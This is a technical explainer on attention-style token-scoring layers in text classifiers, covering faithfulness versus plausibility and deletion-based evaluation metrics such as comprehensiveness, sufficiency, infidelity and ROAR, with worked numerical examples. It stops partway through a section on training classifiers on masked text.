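# Interpretable attention-style layers for text classifiers: faithfulness and accuracy

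## What a token-scoring layer adds to a text classifier

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of several classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, positive or negative for a film review, or the right department for a customer's message. For a long time, most classifiers worked from word counts. Raschka (2026), in *Language Models for Text Classification*, describes the usual method, which is to count how often each vocabulary word occurs in the text and use logistic regression to learn one weight per word. The model is easy to interpret because each weight shows how far a word pushes the prediction and in which direction. But it ignores word order, so "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" get the same prediction.

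Neural classifiers keep word order, but they convert text into long vectors of numbers at an early stage. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) points out that people cannot easily interpret the dimensions of those vectors. A token-scoring layer is meant to recover a readable list of words. It gives each piece of the input a score, or a keep-or-drop decision, and the builder presents the result as the explanation of the classifier's decision, often as a heat map with the highest-scoring words shaded darkest. But the scores may not reflect what the model used, and the extra layer may make the classifier less accurate.

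### One review through a classifier

A classifier that outputs the probability that a review is positive first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the review "not a waste of time", each of the five words is one token, though a rare word might split into two or three. The classifier then uses a lookup table to get a vector for each token, called its embedding.

The encoder then turns the five embeddings into five new vectors, h_1 to h_5, one for each position. In the early studies of attention as explanation, the encoder was usually a BiLSTM, a network that processes the text in both directions. Newer classifiers mostly use a transformer such as BERT.

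The classifier now has five vectors and needs one. Pooling attention is a layer that takes a weighted average of them. In the form that Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, give for a single input text, the layer first computes a score for each position:

e_i = v · tanh(W h_i)

Training sets the matrix W and the vector v. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are all positive and add up to 1:

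a_i = exp(e_i) / (exp(e_1) + … + exp(e_5))

The weighted sum c = a_1 h_1 + … + a_5 h_5 represents the whole review. An output layer computes w · c plus a constant and converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. With more than two classes, it computes one such number per class and applies a second softmax. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, use the same pipeline but add a query vector inside the tanh, which matters for question answering, where the weights should depend on the question.

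Here is the review with invented numbers and the constant set to zero.

| Token | Score e_i | Weight a_i | w · h_i | a_i × (w · h_i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| a | −1.0 | 0.03 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| waste | 2.0 | 0.59 | 2.0 | 1.18 |
| of | −1.0 | 0.03 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| time | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.3 | 0.04 |

The last column adds up to 1.33, which gives a probability of 0.79 that the review is positive. The heat map would show only the weights, and someone who saw "waste" shaded darkest would probably think it counted against the film. In this model, it contributes most to the positive prediction. An attention weight cannot be negative, so it shows the size of a position's share in the sum but not which class the position supports.

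### Pooling attention and self-attention

Transformers have attention inside the encoder as well, and the shared name causes a good deal of confusion. In self-attention every position produces three vectors, a query, a key and a value. The layer compares each query with all the keys and uses the resulting weights to average the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query vector. Row i of the softmax holds the shares that all the positions have in the new vector at position i. So self-attention takes in five vectors and puts out five vectors, whereas pooling attention puts out one.

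A transformer also runs self-attention many times, in parallel "heads" and in successive layers. BERT has 144 heads, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026). Ignoring the special tokens BERT adds, the five-word review therefore yields 144 tables of 25 weights each, or 3,600 numbers, compared with five from a pooling layer. It is not obvious which of the 3,600 to show. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) reports that preliminary experiments gave little hope of finding a single layer or head in BERT-like models that gives plausible explanations, and it uses a BiLSTM with a pooling layer instead. Most of the debate about attention as explanation concerns classifiers of that kind.

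### A weight on a position need not be a weight on a word

In the example, h_3, the vector at "waste", pushed the prediction towards "positive". That can happen because the encoder mixes the other words, including "not", into h_3 before the pooling layer receives it.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much BERT mixes information from different tokens. They ran 408 examples, averaging 58 tokens each, through the pretrained model. For the vector at each position, they computed the gradient with respect to every input token, which measures how strongly the vector responds to a small change in that token. They then converted the sizes of these gradients into shares. The position's own token had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token had a larger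 share than the position's own in 30% of cases.

The last layer's vector still retains information about the original word. The word's 10.7% contribution is about six times the under 2% that an even split among 58 tokens would give. Brunner and colleagues could also recover the original token from this vector 93% of the time, using a learned linear map and a search for the nearest token in the same text. But most of the vector's content comes from elsewhere, so a large weight on h_3 in a token-scoring layer means that the classifier draws on whatever the encoder put in that vector. The contribution estimate relies on gradients, which only approximate the mixing locally, and a classifier fine-tuned for another task could mix more or less.

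The same worry applies to BiLSTMs. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) suspect that a word's encoder vector becomes less closely tied to the word because the training objective doesn't require the vector to retain it. An encoder that processes each token separately could avoid the problem, and Jain and Wallace found that attention weights agree better with other measures of importance in such models. But "not" can then no longer change what "waste" contributes, and capturing that kind of interaction is much of the reason for having an encoder.

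### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. People often confuse the two, but an explanation can have either without the other.

Some film reviewers write their rating into the text. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier findings that BERT sentiment classifiers learn to largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a pattern like "3 out of 10". If the heat map for such a classifier shaded "dull" and "wooden" instead, readers would find it convincing, but it would mislead them about the model. A map that shaded only the rating would be faithful, though it would tell readers less about the film.

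In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou and colleagues (2021) deliberately built a case of this sort. They randomly labelled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Nothing else in the text could predict the label. A BiLSTM with pooling attention reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention. Across eleven training runs the average was 10.3%, still close to what random weights would give. A likely reason is the mixing described above, since a BiLSTM can carry information from "the" to any other position, and the attention can pick it up there. Because the set-up is artificial, the researchers knew beforehand what a faithful explanation would have to show, which nobody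 knows for an ordinary dataset.

How much faithfulness matters depends on how people use the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They also argue that testing an explanation on users doesn't measure its faithfulness. If a system highlighted random content words when the classifier was right and random punctuation when it was wrong, users would soon make better decisions with it, because the nicer-looking highlights would accompany correct answers. But the highlights would not show how the model works. Tests of faithfulness therefore have to examine the model itself, for instance by deleting the highlighted tokens and recording how the output changes. Since any explanation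 simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead of giving a yes or no.

### Three designs and the accuracy cost

Developers who want something better than plain pooling attention have three main options. They can keep the soft weights and add a term to the training objective that trains the weights to agree with what the model uses. They can switch to hard selection, in which one part of the model (the selector) picks a subset of tokens called the rationale and another part (the predictor) classifies from the rationale alone. Or they can build the classifier so that it computes one contribution per token and its output score is exactly the sum of those contributions.

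Hard selection and exact addition give a guarantee by construction, but Jacovi and Goldberg caution that someone still has to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". When Zhou and colleagues planted both useful and useless grammatical articles in beer reviews, selection models reached over 97% accuracy but often selected useless articles too. The predictions depended only on the selected tokens, as the design guarantees, but the selection still misled the reader about which of those tokens mattered.

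The accuracy drop from a layer is the classifier's accuracy without the layer minus its accuracy with it, in percentage points. If a classifier gets 93% of test reviews right without the layer and 91.5% with it, the drop is 1.5 points. Kadem and Zheng write that guaranteeing interpretability is generally expected to reduce capability, but that it doesn't always do so.

### Who needs the scores, and the alternative

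Developers have the clearest need for faithful scores, because they want to find out whether a classifier has learned a shortcut like the written-out rating before it fails on reviews that lack one. People who must answer for individual decisions, like the judge, need them too. Plausibility may well be enough for people who only want to finish a task faster. Bastings and Filippova mention an experiment in which highlights trained on human annotations helped people do that.

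None of these users necessarily needs a new layer. A post-hoc method explains a finished classifier without changing it or its accuracy. Gradient methods compute how sensitive the output is to each token's embedding, which takes only one backward pass. LIME, a widely used method, masks or removes random subsets of the tokens and fits a simple linear model to the results. Leave-one-out deletes each token in turn and records the change in the output, which takes n + 1 runs for a text of n tokens. Bastings and Filippova argue that a developer who wants to know which tokens mattered has no compelling reason to use attention at all. Most post-hoc methods follow the whole computation from input to output, while attention weights describe one point in the middle of it.

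That argument seems right about plain attention weights, and it means that any new layer has to be better than post-hoc methods, which do not reduce accuracy. But post-hoc methods can disagree with each other, so they are not a settled reference either. Bastings and colleagues applied several to the same BERT model and found a film-review sentence for which one gradient method ranks the token "eastwood" highest, while LIME and another gradient method rank it lowest. A developer could not tell from these rankings whether the classifier reacts to actors' names.

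### Text classifiers in 2026

Whether a builder can add a layer at all depends on the kind of classifier. Three kinds are in common use.

The oldest of them is the fine-tuned encoder, a pretrained transformer such as BERT with a small output layer on top, trained on labelled examples of the task. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared such encoders with two prompted language models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which receive the task as written instructions and generate the label as text. Neither language model is recent now. On four standard sentiment and topic benchmarks, the encoders matched or beat the language models, cost much less and responded faster.

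Typed decision models arrived in September 2026, when Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, announced a model called Jev from the company TypeSafe. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, define the type as a function that takes a text (the "state"), a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option:

(s, q, {o_1, …, o_k}) → (p_1, …, p_k), with p_1 + … + p_k = 1

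An ordinary classifier has its classes built into its weights, with one output column per class. A typed decision model generates no text and applies the same scoring function to every option, so the caller can supply different options with each request. For example, a caller could send the review "not a waste of time", ask what the reviewer thought of the film, and offer the options "liked it" and "disliked it". Imitations followed quickly, and *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) mentions a leaderboard with about 150 open models of this kind.

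Fine-tuning remained the most accurate option in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026), which replaced the published method with Jev on 46 test sets from 23 research papers. Without any training examples, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 46, mostly where the labels could be applied from their names alone.

For explanations, access to the inside of the model matters most. Laya, a typed decision model with openly available weights, is essentially an encoder. It places a marker token before each option, runs the options and the text through the encoder together, and computes each option's score from the vector at its marker. A builder can in principle attach a token-scoring layer to Laya or to any fine-tuned encoder, but this may greatly reduce accuracy. Brom and Weigang report a loss of about 30 points from an additive output layer for typed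 decisions.

Jev is available only through TypeSafe's servers, and the company has not published Jev's architecture. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, asks which signals in a message lead Jev to mark it as spam, and notes that the caller gets back only numbers. Callers cannot get gradients either, so they can only change the text and see how the probabilities change. This is awkward because Jev rounds the probabilities to two decimals. In Brom and Weigang's tests, about three quarters of Jev's answers put exactly 1.00 on one option, so deleting a single word can have a real effect that never shows in the output.

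## How to score an explanation by deleting tokens

A deletion test removes the tokens that an explanation ranks highest, runs the classifier on the rest and measures how much the output changes. If the classifier relied on those tokens, the output should change. Versions of the test differ in which tokens they delete or keep and in how they turn the change into a score, and these details can determine which explanation scores best.

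### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, defined the two measures that much later work has adopted. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. For a text x and a rationale R, the tester runs the classifier on the full text, on the text without the rationale, and on the rationale alone. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

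sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

p is always the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the full text, even if it predicts another class after the deletion. High comprehensiveness is good because it means that p fell sharply when the rationale was deleted. For sufficiency, a low score is better, since the rationale alone then gives nearly the same p as the full text. The name "sufficiency" suggests the opposite, and some researchers reverse the scale. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, subtract the fall in p from 1, so that higher is better.

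Suppose that a classifier calls the review "Not bad, enjoyable" positive with probability 0.90. One explanation offers "enjoyable" as the rationale and another offers "not". With invented probabilities, the scores are:

| Rationale | p without it | p of it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "enjoyable" | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 | 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 |
| B: "not" | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |

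Rationale B has the better comprehensiveness and rationale A the better sufficiency. Both are partly right about the model. The classifier uses "not", since deleting it leaves "bad, enjoyable" and halves the probability. But "enjoyable" alone is almost enough to support the prediction. Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on the chosen words, and sufficiency tests whether those words can support it alone. If only one score is reported, the choice of score determines which rationale looks better.

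### How many tokens to delete

Attention weights and other soft scores rank the tokens but do not determine how many belong in the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues keep the top-ranked tokens, up to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. This takes little computation, but the result may depend on the cutoff.

Suppose explanation A ranks the words in the small review as "enjoyable", "bad", "not", and explanation B ranks them in the opposite order. The probabilities above cover the text left after every deletion needed. For example, deleting "not bad" leaves "enjoyable".

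| Ranking | Comprehensiveness, top 1 | Top 2 | Mean | Sufficiency, top 1 | Top 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.375 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.235 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.235 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

B's comprehensiveness drops from 0.45 to 0.02 when the rationale grows from "not" to "not bad". Deleting only "not" leaves "bad", which counts against the film, but deleting both words leaves only "enjoyable". A has the better mean score on both measures.

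Averaging over several lengths makes the score less dependent on one cut. The average goes by the name AOPC, for area over the perturbation curve. With B as the set of lengths and |B| as their number,

AOPC comprehensiveness = (1 / |B|) × Σ [p(x) − p(x without the top q% of tokens)], summed over q in B

and sufficiency works the same way with the top q% kept. DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50%. Their published formula divides by |B| + 1, while Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, divide by |B| as above. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, average over every length from one token to the whole text. Scores from different formulas are not comparable.

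DeYoung and colleagues tested a BERT-based classifier on film reviews. Average comprehensiveness was 0.129 for attention weights, 0.187 for LIME's scores and 0.058 for random rankings.

Percentage steps can be too small for short texts and too large for long ones. In a review of 20 tokens, 1% is a fifth of a token, so a tester who rounds up deletes one token at both the 1% and the 5% step and counts the top token twice. The film reviews in ERASER average 774 tokens, so even the 1% step deletes about eight. If the interface highlights three words, none of the five steps deletes only those three. It seems best to report the score for deleting as many words as the interface highlights, alongside the average.

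### Flip rate

The flip rate is the share of texts whose predicted class changes when the tester deletes the top-ranked token. In the example, deleting "not" takes the probability to 0.45 and flips the prediction, while deleting "enjoyable" leaves it at 0.75. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) also lists a related measure, the fraction of tokens that the tester has to delete, in ranked order, before the class changes. A lower fraction is better, and a text whose class never changes counts as 1.

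Flip rates are easy to explain to people who don't work with probabilities, but they discard most of the information. Chan and colleagues tested how often each measure scores a real explanation above random scores for the same text. For BERT, averaged over three datasets, comprehensiveness did so 76.7% of the time, sufficiency 73.6%, the fraction of tokens 67.6% and the top-token flip 8.1%. The last figure is low mostly because of ties. Deleting one token rarely changes the class, so the real explanation and the random one usually both score zero. A flip rate is therefore little help in judging the explanation of a single text, though it may still separate two explanation methods over a large test set.

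### Infidelity

Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and flip rate use only the order of the scores. Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also uses their size. It treats each score as a prediction of how much the output will fall. When the tester deletes a set D of tokens, the predicted fall is the sum of their scores:

infidelity = mean over D of [(sum of the scores in D) − (p(x) − p(x without D))]²

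Lower values are better. Yeh and colleagues' definition is more general. It allows any change to the input, such as added noise, and weights each score by the size of the change. For deletions, it reduces to the formula above.

Suppose one layer gives "not", "bad" and "enjoyable" attention weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When the tester deletes "not" or "enjoyable" alone, the actual falls are 0.45 and 0.15. The first layer's infidelity is (0.25² + 0.45²) / 2 = 0.13, and the second layer's is (0.05² + 0.05²) / 2 = 0.0025. When the tester instead deletes "not" and "bad" together, or "bad" and "enjoyable" together, the actual falls are 0.02 and 0.60. The first layer's infidelity is then 0.09 and the second's is 0.31, so the first layer now has the lower infidelity.

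The choice of deletions thus largely decides which explanation scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove this in general. The best explanation is leave-one-out if the tester removes one feature at a time, and the gradient if the tester makes tiny changes to one feature at a time.

Attention weights also cause a problem because they always add up to 1. If a classifier's output barely changes under any deletion, the weights predict drops that are far too large, even when they rank the tokens in exactly the right order. A tester who uses infidelity on attention weights should rescale them first and report how.

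### Choices that change the score

*Probability or logit.* A logit is the number that the output layer computes before converting it to a probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains the logit, while the ERASER measures use the probability. The difference is largest for confident predictions. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is only 0.009 in probability, but it is 2.3 in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Starting from 0.90, the same fall in log-odds would take the probability down to 0.47. Averaging the falls in probability therefore gives little weight to texts on which the classifier is very sure. With more than two classes, log-odds are safer than the raw logit, because a class's logit can fall without changing its probability if all the other logits fall by the same amount.

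DeYoung and colleagues delete tokens, which moves the remaining words together and can create new phrases. Edin and colleagues replace each token with BERT's mask token, which keeps the positions. Both methods can produce out-of-distribution inputs. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues used such inputs to inflate both ERASER scores without changing the model's predictions or explanations on normal texts (*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, 2023). *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) compares soft deletion with the usual hard deletion, and the two can rank explanation methods differently.

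Testers have to choose between signed and absolute values for both the token scores and the change in output. Some explanations give negative scores to tokens that count against the predicted class. Ranking by magnitude deletes these along with the supporting tokens, and their effects can cancel out. Ranking by signed score deletes the supporting tokens first, which suits comprehensiveness better because it measures a fall in output. For the change in output, DeYoung and colleagues keep negative values, which mean that the classifier became more confident after the deletion. Carton and colleagues set them to zero. Other measures take the absolute change, so a rise of 0.2 counts as much as a fall of 0.2. This makes sense if the scores are meant to show only that a token matters, but not if they are meant to show that it supports the prediction.

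To explain what the classifier did, the tester should measure the change in the probability of the predicted class. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses the correct class instead, which gives the same result whenever the classifier is right. But suppose the classifier wrongly calls a negative review positive with probability 0.90, and deleting one word lowers this to 0.45. For the predicted class, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45. For the correct class, it is 0.10 − 0.55 = −0.45, so the word that caused the error looks like a bad explanation.

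### Redundant words

When a text contains two pieces of evidence that are each enough for a prediction, the classifier can still make that prediction after one is deleted. Carton and colleagues give the example of a Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, only one of which the annotator highlighted. Keeping only that attack fully preserved the classifier's prediction, yet deleting it lowered the probability by just 0.001. This low comprehensiveness correctly shows that the rationale left out some evidence, but it does not mean the classifier ignored the highlighted attack.

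Highlighting both attacks would help in that case, but it doesn't remove the problem from an average over several lengths. Edin and colleagues show this with a toy model of four yes-or-no inputs:

output = 0.7 × (x_1 or x_2) + 0.3 × (x_3 or x_4)

With all four inputs present, the output is 1. The best possible order deletes x_1 and x_2 first. After each successive deletion, the output has fallen by a total of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, which gives a mean of 0.6. No explanation of this model can score higher, however faithful it is. If each "or" becomes an "and", the falls are 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, and the maximum score rises to 0.925. The maximum also differs between models without redundancy. An exact explanation scores 0.75 for a linear model with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but 0.90 for one with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, because the second model relies on fewer inputs.

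The best attainable score also varies between trained classifiers. Edin and colleagues tried every deletion order on short Yelp reviews and found that it was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and around 0.8 for one BERT model. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

This matters a great deal for anyone who adds a token-scoring layer, because the classifier with the layer and the classifier without it are two different models. A higher raw comprehensiveness after the change may mean only that the new model relies on fewer words. Edin and colleagues recommend rescaling each score by the lowest and highest values that any deletion order could reach for that model and text:

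normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

On one A100 GPU, a search for approximate limits took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and about ten minutes for 512 tokens. Rescaling often changed which model looked most faithful but rarely changed the ranking of explanation methods within one model. Raw scores are therefore probably good enough for comparing a layer's weights with LIME on the same classifier.

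Carton and colleagues propose a correction that needs less computation. They divide each fall by the fall from deleting the whole text, which addresses a different distortion. Their attack detector predicts "no attack" for an empty text, so an empty rationale looks almost perfectly sufficient for every harmless comment. Dividing by the whole-text fall exposes this problem but doesn't correct for redundant words.

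### Why the measures disagree

For the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", from the study by Chan and colleagues, LIME's explanation ranked best of four by the fraction of tokens needed to flip the prediction and worst by sufficiency. Leave-one-out had the opposite result. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such conflicts are inherent in the measures. They call two measures rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model, input and pair of explanations, the measures give opposite strict rankings. A single constructed case shows that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are all rank-non-equivalent to each other.

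Their model has four features, which can stand for four tokens. Deleting them one at a time lowers the output by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Infidelity uses these single deletions, and the other two measures use each explanation's top two tokens.

| Explanation | Scores for tokens 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
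|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Y | 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Z | 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

X exactly predicts the effect of deleting each token on its own, yet it is the worst of the three on both other measures. Deleting either token 3 or token 4 alone has little effect, but deleting both lowers the output by 0.95, and only Z selects that pair. The proof shows that this kind of conflict can occur even when adding a token never lowers the model's output, but it doesn't show how often real explanations conflict this way.

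To show where such measures differ, Shanklin and colleagues split each of eight measures into comparisons (which altered inputs to test), an assessment rule (what response counts in the explanation's favour) and aggregation (how to combine the results). Flip rate is not one of the eight, but it can be split the same way.

| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment rule | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
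| Comprehensiveness | Text without the rationale | A larger fall is better | Mean over lengths, if several |
| Sufficiency | Rationale alone | A smaller fall is better | Mean over lengths, if several |
| Infidelity | Deletions from a chosen distribution | A smaller squared gap is better | Mean over deletions |
| Flip rate | Text without the top token | A change of class is better | Share of texts |

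They argue that the measures disagree because the explanations are ambiguous. A highlighted set of words could mean "the prediction depends on these" or "these are enough for the prediction", and the highlighting doesn't show which. Until someone chooses a meaning, there is no single fact for the measures to agree on. This seems right, and it means that better measurement alone won't produce one correct faithfulness score. The right meaning to choose depends on how the explanation will be used.

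### How a setting narrows the choice

Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. A notice must state the principal reasons for the refusal, and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons. It takes the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, and divides it among factors such as credit history using Shapley values, which average each factor's effect over all the orders in which the factors can be switched between the two profiles. It then names the factors with the largest shares as the reasons.

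A notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and it should help applicants see where they fell short. Both purposes favour a reference profile just above the approval line. One of the official examples compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although its published example uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of each predictor.

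How to score combined effects is still an open question. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice that gives two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries, even though correcting the credit history alone would lower the log-odds by 4. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one would then change nothing, so neither would appear in the notice, which is the same problem that redundant words cause in text classification.

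The best score for a text classifier's explanation depends on how the explanation will be used. If a developer suspects that a film-review classifier relies on written-out ratings, comprehensiveness or a flip rate can test this, as long as the tester deletes every copy of the rating. If a moderator reads only the highlighted words of a long complaint, those words need to be enough to produce the prediction, so sufficiency fits better. Infidelity is worth computing only if the interface shows numbers and readers will interpret them as the size of each word's effect.

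## How to make the deletion test valid

A deletion test gives a classifier texts with gaps, which are out-of-distribution inputs because the classifier was trained on whole texts. If the predicted class loses probability, the cause may be the loss of important words or the gaps themselves. This problem affects comprehensiveness, sufficiency, flip rate and infidelity. It also affects LIME and leave-one-out, which compute their scores by deleting words.

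### Importance or confusion

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect on images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, and a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the drop came from the images looking unfamiliar, not from lost information. Short texts have less redundancy than photographs, so the numbers don't carry over, but the effect of unfamiliar input can still be mistaken for the effect of lost information.

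Deleting features without retraining the model can even make a bad explanation look good. Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, to test a ranking that put the twelve useless features first. When they removed those features without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly, which wrongly suggested that the ranking had identified important features.

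Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a stronger form. They argue that for a particular trained classifier, replacing words clearly causes the change in output, but they question what determines the size of that change. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with the mask token. Every explanation then depends on the output for a lone mask token, which never occurred in the training data. The importance score therefore largely reflects the model's starting point and settings such as the random seed, while readers expect it to show what the classifier learned from the data.

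Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens in five ways and compared how much accuracy BERT and RoBERTa classifiers lost. Replacing tokens with the mask token, or switching them off in the transformer's attention, reduced accuracy the least. Deleting them from the text, as DeYoung and colleagues do, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more on film-review sentences. A tester who cannot retrain the classifier should therefore use one of the two milder methods, though the altered text will still be unlike the classifier's training data.

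### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) turns these worries into two conditions for a faithful explanation. The paper comes from Guide Labs, a company that trains language models with interpretability built in. Both conditions refer to interventions, which are changes a tester makes to the input or to the inside of the model.

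Agreement means that the scores predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out:

|observed change in output − change predicted from the scores| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a tolerance. Validity means that training covered the intervention, either because the model saw inputs altered in that way or because the training objective explicitly prepared it for them.

In the earlier example "Not bad, enjoyable", deleting "not" lowered the probability by 0.45. A layer that gives "not" a score of 0.50 is off by 0.05, which satisfies agreement if the tolerance is 0.1. But if the classifier was never trained on texts with gaps, the 0.45 is unreliable, and predicting it correctly proves little. Leave-one-out shows why both conditions are necessary. Its scores are the measured effects of single deletions, so on those deletions it agrees perfectly with any classifier, including one that responds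 to gaps almost at random.

Infidelity is the only deletion measure that tests agreement, and attention weights need rescaling before it can be applied to them. The definition lets whoever makes the claim choose the interventions and tolerance. As the examples of infidelity showed, a layer can agree for single tokens and fail badly for pairs. A claim of faithfulness in this sense is therefore informative only if it specifies which deletions it covers.

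### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester computes importance scores for every example in the training and test sets and replaces the top-ranked share of each input with an uninformative value. The tester then trains a new model from scratch on the altered training set and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. The tester repeats this at several removal levels, with five training runs at each, and compares the results with random removal. If accuracy falls further than it does with random removal, the top-ranked parts contained information that mattered. On photographs, plain gradients and integrated gradients (which average gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one) did no better than random rankings.

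A poor result is hard to interpret, though, because words in a text can be redundant. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a faithful explanation might rank "great" first, but a model retrained without it can learn to rely on "liked", so accuracy stays high.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text and addressed this problem by recomputing the explanation after each retraining. They mask the top 10% of tokens, retrain, compute importance scores with the new model, mask another 10%, and so on. Once "great" is masked, a faithful explanation of the new model should rank "liked" highly, so the next round masks it too. On Hooker and colleagues' artificial dataset, where the informative features are redundant, this recursive version matched the ideal removal order, unlike ordinary ROAR.

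They summarise the resulting curve in one number:

relative area = (area between the random curve and the explanation's curve) / (area between the random curve and the accuracy at full masking)

Suppose accuracy is 90% on full texts and 50% on fully masked ones. Masking half the tokens lowers accuracy to 80% if the tokens are picked at random and to 60% if they are picked using the explanation. With straight lines between these points, the areas are 10 and 25, so the score is 10/25, or 40%. A score of zero or less means the explanation did no better than random masking.

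The results varied greatly by task. For a BiLSTM with pooling attention, attention weights scored 36.5% on a dataset of sentence pairs and integrated gradients scored −13.9%. On single sentences from film reviews, integrated gradients did better, with 37.8% against 15.7% for attention. Attention was among the better methods on most of the eight datasets. For most methods, the largest drop in accuracy usually came within the top-ranked 10 or 20% of tokens.

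A retrained model can learn to infer the correct label from which words are masked, because the scores used to choose those words explain that label. If an explanation ranks "bad" highly in negative reviews, the tester masks it there but not in positive reviews. The retrained model can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review, and accuracy may go up after a deletion. Madsen and colleagues saw a small rise of this kind in one RoBERTa experiment. They argue that the leak can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but not more.

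The more serious limit for a builder is that ROAR tests new models with the same architecture, not the classifier that users will get. Its result therefore describes what to expect on average from that architecture on that dataset. ROAR also requires many training runs. With nine masking levels between 10 and 90% and five runs at each, comparing one explanation method with chance takes 45 runs for the method and another 45 for the random curve.

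### Training the classifier on masked text

A remedy that takes less compute is to train the classifier once to handle masked text, then run the deletion test on that same classifier. Hase and colleagues did this by adding a second copy of every example to each training batch. Each copy keeps the original label and a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens.

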